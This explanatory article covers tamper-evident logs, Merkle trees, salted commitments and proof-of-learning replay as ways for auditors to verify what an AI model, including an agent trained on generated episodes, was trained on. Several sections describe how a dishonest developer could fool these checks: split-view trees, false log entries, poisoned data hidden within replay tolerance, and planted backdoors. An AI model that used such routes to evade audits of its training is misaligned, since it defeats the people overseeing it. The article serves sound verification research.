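# Tamper-evident records and proofs of what an AI model was trained on, including experience generated during training

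## What a developer would have to prove about its training data

Verifying training data means showing someone who took no part in building an AI model which data went into it. The *developer* trains the model and makes a claim about the data, and the *auditor* checks the claim (technical papers usually call them the prover and the verifier). At present, outsiders such as customers and regulators mostly have to take the developer's word. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observe in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that this reliance on trust and reputation works less well as the number of developers grows.

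A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its training files, a short fingerprint that lets anyone who later receives the files confirm that they still match. The hash doesn't prove that the model was trained on those files. That is harder to prove, especially when the data did not exist before training began. Some agents now learn largely from experience that another neural network generates while they train. The most difficult case is a developer that wants to convince an auditor of what generated experience shaped its model while keeping that experience secret.

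### One step of training

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its *weights*. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step the training program takes some examples from the data, the *batch*, and runs the network on them. A *loss* function turns the network's errors into a single number, where lower is better. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

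$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Practical methods add refinements, but the old weights, the batch and the settings still determine the new weights.

The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Developers of large models already do this routinely. For example, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens (word fragments), so the network was trained on about 490 million tokens between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints don't list those tokens, so an auditor also needs the rest of the *training transcript*, which consists of the data in the order it was used, the code and settings,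 and the checkpoints.

### Learning from experience that nobody collected

Reinforcement learning changes where the batch comes from. The network in training is now a *policy*, which takes in the current situation and outputs an action. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes one round for a language model: the program gives the model a prompt, samples several responses, assigns each a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights so that responses with higher reward become more likely. In longer tasks, the policy acts, receives an observation from its environment, and acts again. One recorded run, with its observations, actions and rewards, is an *episode*, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout".

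The environment may be real, such as a robot's workshop or a live search engine, or it may be a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, learns inside a world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained that model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A round of reinforcement learning then goes as follows.

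1. The program picks a stretch of the recording as a starting point.
2. The policy outputs a mouse and keyboard action, the world model predicts what comes next, the policy outputs another action on the basis of that prediction, and so on.
3. Another part of the network, trained to predict rewards, scores the resulting sequence.
4. A gradient step makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the others less likely.

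The next round uses the changed policy. The game itself never runs during any of this.

Dreamer 4's world model stays frozen in this phase, but that is a design choice. An earlier agent, DreamerV3, trains its world model and policy concurrently while it keeps playing in the real environment (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers loops in which the policy's episodes refine the world model, which then generates the next episodes.

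Another survey, *World Models* (2026), treats imagined sequences as additional training data. That seems right for an auditor's purposes, because they enter the update rule exactly where a text corpus would. But $B_t$ now depends on $w_t$, because the generated data follow the current policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes this when contrasting this kind of training with using a model to produce a dataset in advance. Nobody can write down the batch for update 5,000 before update 4,999 has happened, which is a serious obstacle for proofs designed around a fixed dataset.

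No human need have seen any of these episodes. The clearest numbers come from DreamerV2, an agent for Atari games. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, report that its policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, against 50 million inputs from the real games. A person who looked at one state per second would need nearly fifteen thousand years. There would also be little to look at, since the states are lists of numbers internal to the world model, and the program saves time by never turning them into pictures during this part of training. (The Dreamer 4 team did decode some imagined sequences into video, but only to illustrate the paper.)

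People can at least read episodes made of text, but nothing in the process requires anyone to do so. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report by the Qwen Team, presents a language model that simulates a computer terminal, a search engine or a phone for an agent in training. In one experiment, the team expanded a small pool of real recordings into about 4,000 synthetic environments and generated a list of conditions for each task to serve as the automatic reward. Simulation is convenient, and it may also produce better agents. In another of the team's experiments, search agents that practised against a deliberately obstructive simulation scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. These are the developer's own figures, but if similar results appear elsewhere, generated experience will make up more of what agents learn from.

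### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains an agent that operates a computer. Training consists of 10,000 weight updates. For each update, the current policy generates a new batch of 100 episodes in a learned world model that stays fixed throughout the run, so there are one million episodes in all. At the end, the developer has the final weights and a record of the episodes. An auditor wants to know what the agent practised, and in particular whether it practised breaking into other people's computers.

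### Six claims

A developer that says "we can prove what we trained on" could be making any of five claims. People often conflate these claims and sometimes infer a sixth from them.

1. *Inclusion*: a given episode is in the record.
2. *Integrity*: nobody has changed the record since a given date.
3. *Origin*: training on the recorded episodes produced these weights.
4. *Exhaustiveness*: the developer trained on nothing else.
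5. *Property*: the recorded episodes have some stated feature, for instance that none of them rewards a break-in.
6. *Influence*: a given episode changed how the finished agent behaves.

Inclusion and integrity are claims about a file, and hashes can establish both with little computation. Neither shows that the model was trained on that file. The developer could store a million harmless episodes, publish the fingerprint and train on something else entirely, and the fingerprint would still match. Integrity also doesn't show that a record is true, only that it hasn't changed since the day of publication.

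Origin is the claim that the weights came from training on the data in the file, and it is easy to skip. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that a developer may show that a dataset contains no harmful or copyrighted material and still have trained on a different one. A developer may also claim more data than it used, which Choi and colleagues call "data subtraction".

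The developer must prove separately that its record is exhaustive, because an auditor who retrains on the recorded episodes cannot demand the exact match in weights that would seem to rule out other data. Choi and colleagues point out that hardware noise keeps two runs of the same training from ending in exactly the same weights. An auditor who repeats a stretch of the run must therefore accept a near match, and a small amount of undeclared data may fit within that tolerance. They concede that their own tests would miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches of training. A small addition can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

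The claim also has to specify which training it covers. The million episodes in the example came from a world model, which itself learned from recordings of some kind. The rewards may come from another trained network, and the policy may have started as a general language model with its own training history. A record could list every episode of the run and omit all of that. "Nothing else" therefore has to mean nothing else between the run's starting weights and its final weights, with separate claims for any training that came before.

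A property claim is often the one people care about, but its value depends on the claims before it. A proof that no recorded episode rewards a break-in is worth little if the developer might have trained on unrecorded episodes. The property can also be hard to define. Checking that a dataset contains exactly one million episodes only requires counting, but deciding whether an episode rewards a break-in requires judgement. Nobody will read a million episodes, so the developer would have to classify them automatically, with some mistakes. A proof could then show that the classifier flagged nothing, but not that no episode rewards a break-in.

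Claiming that an episode influenced an agent's behaviour is different from claiming that the training program consumed it. Influence means that the finished agent would act differently if it had been trained without the episode. Even a perfect log can't show this, because it records only the run that took place. Someone would have to retrain without the episode, or estimate the result. Reuel and colleagues separate the two in their taxonomy, which treats attributing behaviour to data as a form of assessment (finding things out about a system) and confirming what the training data were as a form of verification (checking a stated claim).

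Consuming data and learning can each happen without the other. In DreamerV3, a second network, the critic, forecasts how much reward will follow from each situation, and an imagined action changes the policy in proportion to the difference between the result and the forecast. Where the forecast was exactly right, the reward contributes nothing to the policy's update, so the program has consumed the data but, in this respect, learned nothing from them. Clay and colleagues produced a cruder version of this effect by rewarding language models for producing one particular film quotation, with no partial credit. Models that had almost no chance of producing the line beforehand never earned the reward and did not learn the line, however much they were sampled.

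Data can also influence a policy without entering its training batches. DreamerV2's policy learns only from imagined sequences, which its world model generates. But the world model learned what Atari games are like from real screens, and the imagined sequences start from encoded versions of those screens, so the real data shapes everything the policy practises. A record of the generated sequences alone would be a poor guide to where the agent's behaviour came from.

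### Who would ask for proof, and why the developer would rather not show the data

Different people need different items from the list. An auditor who tests a model for dangerous abilities wants proof of origin and exhaustiveness. Choi and colleagues argue that probing a model from outside can miss abilities that someone has hidden, and that an auditor can choose better tests if it knows, for example, whether the training data included texts on writing cyber-exploits. A regulator is more likely to want proof that all the data actually used has a certain property. Reuel and colleagues mention compliance with the European Union's data protection regulation and with the terms of copyright licences. A buyer may worry instead that the developer will fraudulently charge for training it never carried out.

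Proving what a model was trained on is hardest between states that have agreed to limit military AI. Each has to assume that the other has the means and motive to cheat, and each will be especially unwilling to hand over its data.

Scientific readers belong on the list too, because some headline results depend on exhaustiveness claims. Dreamer 4's main result is that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, without practicing in the game. The Qwen Team's result with 4,000 synthetic environments is impressive partly because, by the team's account, the world model was never trained on environments of that type. There is no particular reason to doubt either statement, but checking them would require evidence that something did not happen during training, which a published dataset cannot provide.

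These requirements conflict with the developer's wish for secrecy. Choi and colleagues' proposed procedure requires the developer to give the auditor its training data, weights and code. They assume the auditor can be trusted to keep these safe, and leave confidentiality to future work. Reuel and colleagues say this arrangement raises concerns about intellectual property and security.

Generated episodes are sensitive in ways that a scrape of the public web is not. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes instructions that make the simulated environment fail in chosen ways, with intermittent errors or incomplete results, to expose the agent's weak points. A competitor who read those episodes would learn the training curriculum, and an attacker would get some idea of where the agent used to fail. The episodes also pair each action with the world model's response, so a large enough collection could be used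 to train a copy of that model. Some synthetic tasks, including some of the Qwen Team's, are derived from recordings of real users at work, and private details might survive the rewriting.

So the developer in the example would gladly publish a fingerprint of its million episodes, and perhaps a count, but an auditor who wants to rule out that the model practiced break-ins would ask to read the episodes themselves.

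## Hash chains and Merkle trees: records that show tampering

The fingerprint that this developer would be willing to publish is the output of a *cryptographic hash function*, a fixed public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of bits. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that such a function $H$ be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find a *collision*, meaning two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $H(x) = H(x')$. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but with a good function, finding one is computationally infeasible. SHA-256, a common choice, outputs 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a million episodes.

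The developer makes a *commitment* to the episode $e$ by publishing $H(e)$. A commitment is *binding* if the developer cannot later produce a different episode that fits the published value, and *hiding* if nobody can learn anything about the episode from the published value. The lack of findable collisions makes a bare hash binding but not hiding, which matters for simulated episodes.

### Linking entries into a chain

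A training run produces episodes in order, and a *hash chain* commits the developer to the order as well as the contents. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the usual form:

$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, the sign $\|$ joins two strings end to end, and $C_0$ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the developer logs six entries, publishes $C_6$, and later alters entry 3. $C_1$ and $C_2$ stay the same, but $C_3$ changes, and so do $C_4$, $C_5$ and $C_6$, because each is computed from the value before it. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the altered entries gets a final value that differs from the published $C_6$, which shows that something changed but not where. An auditor who also has the other five original values can trace the change to entry 3, because the first mismatch is at $C_3$.

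The developer can instantly recompute everything from entry 3 onward, and the new chain will be internally consistent. The tampering is detectable only if someone else holds a copy of the original $C_6$.

The sewn, numbered pages of a laboratory notebook make it hard to insert an entry later. Haber and Stornetta wanted the same protection for digital files, without having to trust the service that dates them. In their scheme, a customer sends the service only a document's hash. The service returns a signed, dated certificate that also contains hashes from the previous certificate. A dishonest service can't insert a back-dated document, because other customers already hold the neighbouring certificates. It could cheat only by inventing an entire false chain, long enough to exhaust anyone who checks it link by link.

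They also describe a case very close to a training record, in which a company produces many documents a day and a few later prove incriminating. If the company hashes every document into a daily log and has the log time-stamped each evening, then by the time it knows which documents are incriminating, it can no longer doctor them undetected. Similarly, a developer that published the head of its chain every day would be committed to its episodes before anyone knew which of them would look bad.

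Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to protect a log on a computer that an intruder may take over. The computer uses a secret key to calculate a code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and can't forge codes for earlier entries, because the hash can't be run backwards. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can check all the codes. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that this doesn't protect later entries, because an intruder who controls the computer can make it log anything.

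For an auditor of AI training, that moment may be the beginning of the log, because the party with a motive to falsify it owns the computer. Crosby and Wallach's design doesn't trust the logger at all, even at the beginning, and relies on auditors who keep demanding proofs from it.

### A tree makes the proofs short

Proofs from a hash chain are large. To show that one episode is in a chain of a million, the developer has to supply a hash for every later entry, which averages half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the proof for a single random event at 800 megabytes with a chain and about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

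The developer builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing each episode, joining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash, the *root*, is left. The tree comes from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and Bayer, Haber and Stornetta adapted it to dating documents in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992).

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example combines a left and a right number by computing 7 × left + 3 × right + 5 and keeping the last two digits. This toy rule is only for illustration, because anyone can find collisions for it. The row of numbers above the labels gives the fingerprints of eight episodes.

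```
                   27
            /              \
         52                  86
       /    \              /    \
     30      79          23      40
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   12  47  83  31      65  21  94  59
   e1  e2  e3  e4      e5  e6  e7  e8
```

An auditor holds only the root, 27. The developer hands over episode 6 and claims that it is in the record. The auditor hashes the episode and gets 21. The developer also supplies an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the sibling hashes along the path to the root (65, 40 and 52) and the side on which each belongs. The auditor then calculates:

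1. 65 goes on the left: 7 × 65 + 3 × 21 + 5 = 523, which leaves 23.
2. 40 goes on the right: 7 × 23 + 3 × 40 + 5 = 286, which leaves 86.
3. 52 goes on the left: 7 × 52 + 3 × 86 + 5 = 627, which leaves 27.

The result matches the root, and the auditor has read only one of the eight episodes. If the developer had altered the episode so that its fingerprint was 22, the same steps would have given 26, 07 and 90. With a real hash function, the developer could get a substitute episode past the check only by finding a collision somewhere along the path.

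Each doubling of the record adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 places, enough for the million episodes in the running example, so a proof for any of them takes at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The root is 32 bytes.

Real trees need a precaution that the toy example leaves out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, adds a byte of value 0 to the front of every entry and a byte of value 1 to the front of every pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these prefixes, a dishonest logger could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

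Crosby and Wallach also add labels to the tree. Suppose the developer flags each episode in which the agent opened a network connection. Every node above a flagged episode gets the flag too, and the flags go into the hashes. An auditor can then request all flagged episodes and confirm that none is missing, skipping every branch without a flag. The same method lets a logger delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. Labels would let an auditor narrow down a million episodes with little work, provided the developer set the flags honestly.

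### Checking a record that is still growing

The developer can publish a root before training ends. Suppose it published 52 after four episodes and 27 after eight. To show the auditor that the first four episodes haven't changed, the developer sends one number, 86. The auditor computes 7 × 52 + 3 × 86 + 5 = 627, whose last two digits match the new root, 27, so the new tree contains the old one unchanged. This is called a *consistency proof*. Less convenient sizes take a few more hashes (Laurie and colleagues show a log growing from three entries to seven, which takes four), but a log of $n$ entries never needs more than $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$. If the developer published a root halfway through the running example, it could link that root to the final one with at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

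A log that passes such checks is *append-only*, meaning that new entries go at the end and old ones don't change. *Tamper-evident* means that any alteration produces a mismatch that someone checking the log can detect. But Crosby and Wallach warn that a logger who knows nobody will audit a commitment can freely tamper with whatever it covers.

Neither word means *tamper-proof*. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a log. Preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, a network administrator who attached a printer to a computer for this reason. If the developer in the example loses its million episodes, or says it has, the root remains valid, but the auditor cannot work out from its 32 bytes what the agent practised. A rule that requires developers to publish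 hashes would therefore also need to require them to keep the data.

### Dates

A published root shows that the record existed by the date of publication, so the developer needs to publish the root somewhere the developer can't later edit. Newspapers have worked well because libraries everywhere keep copies. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's scheme since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with Surety's then-current hash circled in the New York Times.

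To show that a record did not exist before some date, its maker has to include something that nobody could have predicted, as Bayer and colleagues explain. For example, the developer could begin each day's log with that morning's lottery numbers and publish the root in the evening, which would show that the log was made that day. This would date only the log, so an episode copied in from last year's files would pass unless the lottery numbers had influenced the episode itself.

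Timestamps also come into doubt if someone learns to find collisions for the hash function they rely on. Haber and Stornetta proposed time-stamping the old certificates again with a newer function before the old one fails. A year later, they and Bayer admitted that this was a mistake. The old certificate contains only the old hash, so a forger could use a collision to attach a different document to it. To prevent this, the document itself has to be hashed with the new function along with its certificate. For a training record, that means rehashing every stored episode, which is another reason keeping only the root isn't enough.

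### Two auditors, two records

Certificate Transparency is the largest deployment of these ideas. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. If the authority signs a certificate for the wrong party, an impostor can pose as, say, a bank. Public logs therefore record certificates in Merkle trees and return a signed timestamp for each, and browsers can reject a certificate that lacks one. The logs give the bank a chance to find a bad certificate but, as Laurie and colleagues stress, don't prevent one from being issued.

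A dishonest developer can defeat these checks by keeping two trees. Suppose the developer shows a copyright regulator a record that omits every episode built from novels, and shows a safety auditor a different record that omits every break-in. Each tree has its own root, and all the inclusion and consistency proofs within each tree are valid. The regulator and the auditor can detect the fraud only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the danger of such *split views* and call comparing roots "gossip", but they don't define a method for it.

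A crude way to fill the gap is to publish each root in a newspaper, so that all readers see the same one. Another is to have independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it, as in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a system for logging the actions of AI agents. In Haber and Stornetta's version, the document's own hash selects $k$ witnesses at random from a large pool, so a forger can't choose accomplices. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pool is corrupt, a forger has to try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ documents to find one that selects only corrupt witnesses. Even with 90% of the pool corrupt, 400 witnesses would mean about $2 \times 10^{18}$ attempts.

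*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building logging into web certificates themselves. Current policies often require two or more signed timestamps per certificate, according to a later version of the draft at the IETF, the internet's standards body. Laurie and colleagues note that timestamps from different logs make it harder for a certificate authority and a log to collude.

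Relying on someone to recognise false entries works poorly for training records. A bank can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but nobody outside the developer has similar knowledge of an episode that a world model generated. Witnesses can ensure that everyone sees the same record, but they can't tell whether an episode is missing from it.

### Guessable episodes need salt

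Haber and Stornetta's solution to the privacy problem, sending a hash in place of a document, works only if nobody can guess the document. A full transcript of an agent's actions may be safe, but a training log will probably also have separate entries for data such as the simulator's random seed, the task settings and the reward. If the reward is always 0 or 1, anyone can find it by hashing both values. If the settings come from a template with 50 websites, 200 tasks and 100 kinds of fault, there are a million possibilities, and a competitor who knows the template can hash them all and look for matches. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a modern graphics card can hash in seconds. Inclusion proofs increase the risk because each one gives the auditor the hash of a neighbouring entry.

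The repair is a *salt*, a string of random bytes $r$ that the developer mixes in before hashing:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, e)$$

With a salt of 32 random bytes, a guesser who has the right episode would still have to search $2^{256}$ possible salts. To open the commitment, the developer reveals $r$ and $e$, and the auditor recomputes $c$. The commitment remains binding because a second salt and episode that gave the same $c$ would be a collision. Each entry needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt would expose the other entries to guessing. The salts for a million entries take up only 32 megabytes.

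A drawback of salting is that outsiders can't check the list without the developer's cooperation. If the hashes were unsalted, an author who suspects that the developer trained on her book could test them herself, at least for an exact copy of the file.

### A whole training run in one tree

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed recording an entire training procedure in a hash tree and signing the root. Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, was concerned about *poisoning*, in which an attacker slips specially made examples into the training data. The leaves of the tree hold the network's architecture and starting weights, the loss function, the optimisation method, the random seeds and other settings, a numbered list of hashes of the training items, and the order in which the program used them. An auditor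 with all of this checks the signature and the hashes, then retrains the network and compares the result with the weights the developer delivered.

The comparison depends on training being deterministic, so that the recorded information completely determines the final weights. If it were, a false record would almost certainly fail to reproduce the right weights. But because of the hardware noise that Choi and colleagues describe, an auditor who insisted on an exact match would reject honest developers. The signed tree is still a good record of what the developer claims to have done, but it can't provide the certainty that Berghoff wanted from the last step.

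Training again from scratch is also expensive. Berghoff's cheaper variant adds checkpoints to the tree and lets the auditor rerun a random selection of the stretches between them. If the developer falsified $a$ of $m$ stretches and the auditor reruns $v$, the chance that all the false ones escape is

$$p = \prod_{i=0}^{v-1}\left(1 - \frac{a}{m-i}\right) \approx e^{-av/m}$$

where the approximation holds as long as $v$ is small compared with $m$. In Berghoff's example, with 2,500 stretches, 50 reruns and 5 false stretches, the developer gets away with it 90% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor would have to rerun about 1,130 stretches, or 45% of the training.

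Five stretches can also hide more training than the records show. Berghoff notes that a developer could record an ordinary number of steps for a stretch that contained far more and was full of poisoned data. An auditor might concentrate on stretches where the weights moved unusually far, but the developer could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the jump.

Storage was manageable for the networks of the time. Berghoff estimates that a checkpoint, including the tree and the optimiser's internal state, takes at most 2 gigabytes for a network of about 134 million weights. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would need up to 1.5 terabytes per checkpoint.

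The sampled version protects the developer's data less well than Berghoff argues. Hashes from the middle of the tree may reveal nothing about the data, but in the checks Berghoff describes, the auditor also receives the hash of every training item. These hashes have no salt, so the auditor can test guesses against the whole list. A numbered list of training items also suits a dataset collected beforehand better than episodes generated during the run.

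### An entry can be false from the start

Suppose the developer rewards its agent for breaking into a simulated server and logs the episode as a routine password reset. It salts and hashes the entry and publishes the root the same evening, and the witnesses sign. Every inclusion and consistency proof for that entry will pass as long as the hash function remains secure. The commitment fixes what the developer wrote and when, but it can't show that the entry is false. The developer could even more easily have left the episode out.

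Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can change it later unnoticed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In his tests, NovaFabric caught all three kinds of tampering he tried, but its records covered only about 65% of the types of evidence that the test scenarios were supposed to produce, so an intact log can still be incomplete.

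Committing to records early makes lying harder, because the developer has to invent false entries during training, before it knows what an auditor will ask, and can't revise them later. A careful developer could still do this. To catch the lie, an auditor has to compare the entries with something the developer couldn't simply make up, such as the weights the training produced.

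## Proof-of-learning: checking a run by replaying parts of it

An auditor can check a training record against the weights by replaying stretches of the training between checkpoints. Berghoff's scheme does this and requires an exact match. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version that tolerates hardware noise and gave the approach its name. A *proof-of-learning* is a record that should convince an auditor that someone did the training that produced a given set of weights.

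Later papers showed that false records could pass these checks with little effort, so the 2021 protocol is now mainly of historical interest. Its successors mostly follow the same outline, but they make the replay exact or calculate the chance of missing a false update.

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning for two uses. The owner of a stolen model could prove to a court who trained it, and a company that runs training on other people's computers could check that those computers did the work.

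### What the developer logs and what the auditor replays

During training, the developer saves:

- the weights, once every $k$ steps
- the index numbers of the data items in every batch
- a signature of those items, which stops the developer from swapping in other data later
- the settings, such as the network's architecture, the optimisation method and the step size

The developer encrypts this log so that only the auditor can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a date. The auditor works through it as follows.

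1. Check the starting weights. A new network starts from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, and a statistical test shows whether the recorded numbers look as if they came from it. If the run started from an existing model, the developer must supply a proof-of-learning for that model too.
2. For each *epoch* (one pass through the dataset), measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and pick the few largest moves.
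3. Load the checkpoint before each of those moves, check the data against the signatures, and train for $k$ steps.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting weights $W'_{t+k}$ and the recorded weights $W_{t+k}$, and accept the stretch only if the distance is within a tolerance $\delta$:

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The test of the starting weights can detect even brief training. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a small image classifier failed it after an average of seven updates, when its accuracy was still barely better than guessing. Requiring proofs of earlier training is burdensome, though. If the agent in the running example began as a general language model, the developer would also need a proof for all of that model's training.

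Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, and they expected a forger's shortcuts to produce large ones. Checking only these saves the auditor work, but it relies on a guess about how forgers behave.

A developer with private data can publish only the signatures at first and hand over batches when the auditor asks for them. Replaying a small part of each epoch can still reveal most of the data, because the training program reshuffles the data every epoch and the auditor sees different items each time. An auditor who replays a fraction $r$ of each of $E$ epochs can expect to see $1-(1-r)^E$ of the dataset, by Jia and colleagues' formula. Their experiments ran for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. Replaying one 12-step stretch per epoch would cover about 3% of the training but show the auditor 99.8% of the data. The running example would reveal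 less, because the program uses each episode only once. Replaying 100 of the 10,000 updates would show the auditor 10,000 of the million episodes, or 1%.

### Why a replay lands near the checkpoint but not on it

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, the first sum is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the second sum rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

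The same thing happens with real number formats. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in two orders. After rounding to 16 bits, one order gives 23.390625 and the other 23.375.

Training consists largely of long sums. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combine the parts. The order of addition affects rounding, and it varies between GPU models because they split the work differently. Even on a single chip, the order can depend on how long each thread waits for data from memory. Two honest runs with the same data, settings and random seed can therefore round differently, and the small differences carry over from each step to the next.

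Jia and colleagues model this by adding a random term $z_t$ to the update rule:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; B_t) + z_t$$

If the noise is independent from step to step, the uncertainty about the path grows linearly with the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

They measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 78,000 steps on 50,000 photographs. They compared the errors with the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. When they replayed the run one step at a time, starting each step from the recorded weights, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the whole run from the same start with the same batches, the final weights differed from the originals by 95.5% of that distance.

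PyTorch, the software used in the experiments, has a deterministic mode that removes some of the noise. It cut the full-run error to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On a larger network, ResNet-50, it didn't reduce the error. Replaying short stretches worked better. With one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, the error stayed well below the distance between unrelated models.

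The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the largest honest error and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. For single steps, the upper limit is about a thousand times the lower one. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance at the average size of a few updates, or letting the law prescribe it. With a tolerance that large, a discrepancy about the size of an ordinary update would pass, and in the running example an ordinary update uses 100 episodes. The auditor can conclude that training on the declared data produces weights close to the recorded ones, but can't rule out the use of other data that had a small effect.

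A tolerance also makes hashes useless for comparing weights, because weights that differ by even one bit have unrelated hashes. So the developer has to store complete checkpoints and hand them over.

### Making the replay exact

If the auditor's weights matched the developer's bit for bit, the auditor could compare 32-byte hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. Researchers have found two ways to get an exact match.

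Srivastava and colleagues keep the noise but stop it from spreading. Both parties compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, which the rounding usually removes. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies that choice where the two would otherwise disagree.

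Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of GPU, training ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The weights were identical for every pairing of developer and auditor GPUs. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The developer could in principle steer the result by choosing how to round borderline values, but the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step. They think this leaves too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they haven't fully analysed it.

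With batches of 512 tokens, the rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. The log's size advantage depends on small batches, because the log grows with the number of tokens. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with batches 960 times as large, which would make the log about 19 gigabytes per step.

The other way is to fix the order of every sum. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. Multiplying two matrices, the most common operation in a neural network, produces a grid of numbers, each a long sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute many of these sums at once but adds the terms of each one in a fixed order. This prevents the GPU from using some of its usual shortcuts, so it runs more slowly. Training a language model with about a billion weights took 67% longer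 on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. This version of RepOps handled only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time.

Exact replay also lets a referee settle disputes with little computation. In Arun and colleagues' system, a customer gives the same training job to two companies. If they return different weights, the referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step where they disagree. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. This works as long as one of the companies is honest. But that company needs all the data, so a developer with secret episodes would have to give them to another firm that trains models.

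Exact replay now also works for runs spread over many GPUs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about four weeks (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). An auditor can replay any step on a single machine, including an Apple computer, and should get exactly the same bits.

This required fixing more than the order of sums. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps now does the same on every chip. The program calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work. It also fixes the order of the data and the order in which the machines combine gradients.

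All of this slows training. Donaghy and colleagues measured training on their six machines as 5.2 times slower than with ordinary optimised software, not counting the time to hash the full training state, which the program did at every step of the actual run. With hashing included, their figures imply a slowdown of about 6.7 times. They expect to remove most of the hashing time by moving that work onto the GPUs. Partly because of the slowdown, they trained on about a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable open model, and their model scored lower on standard tests.

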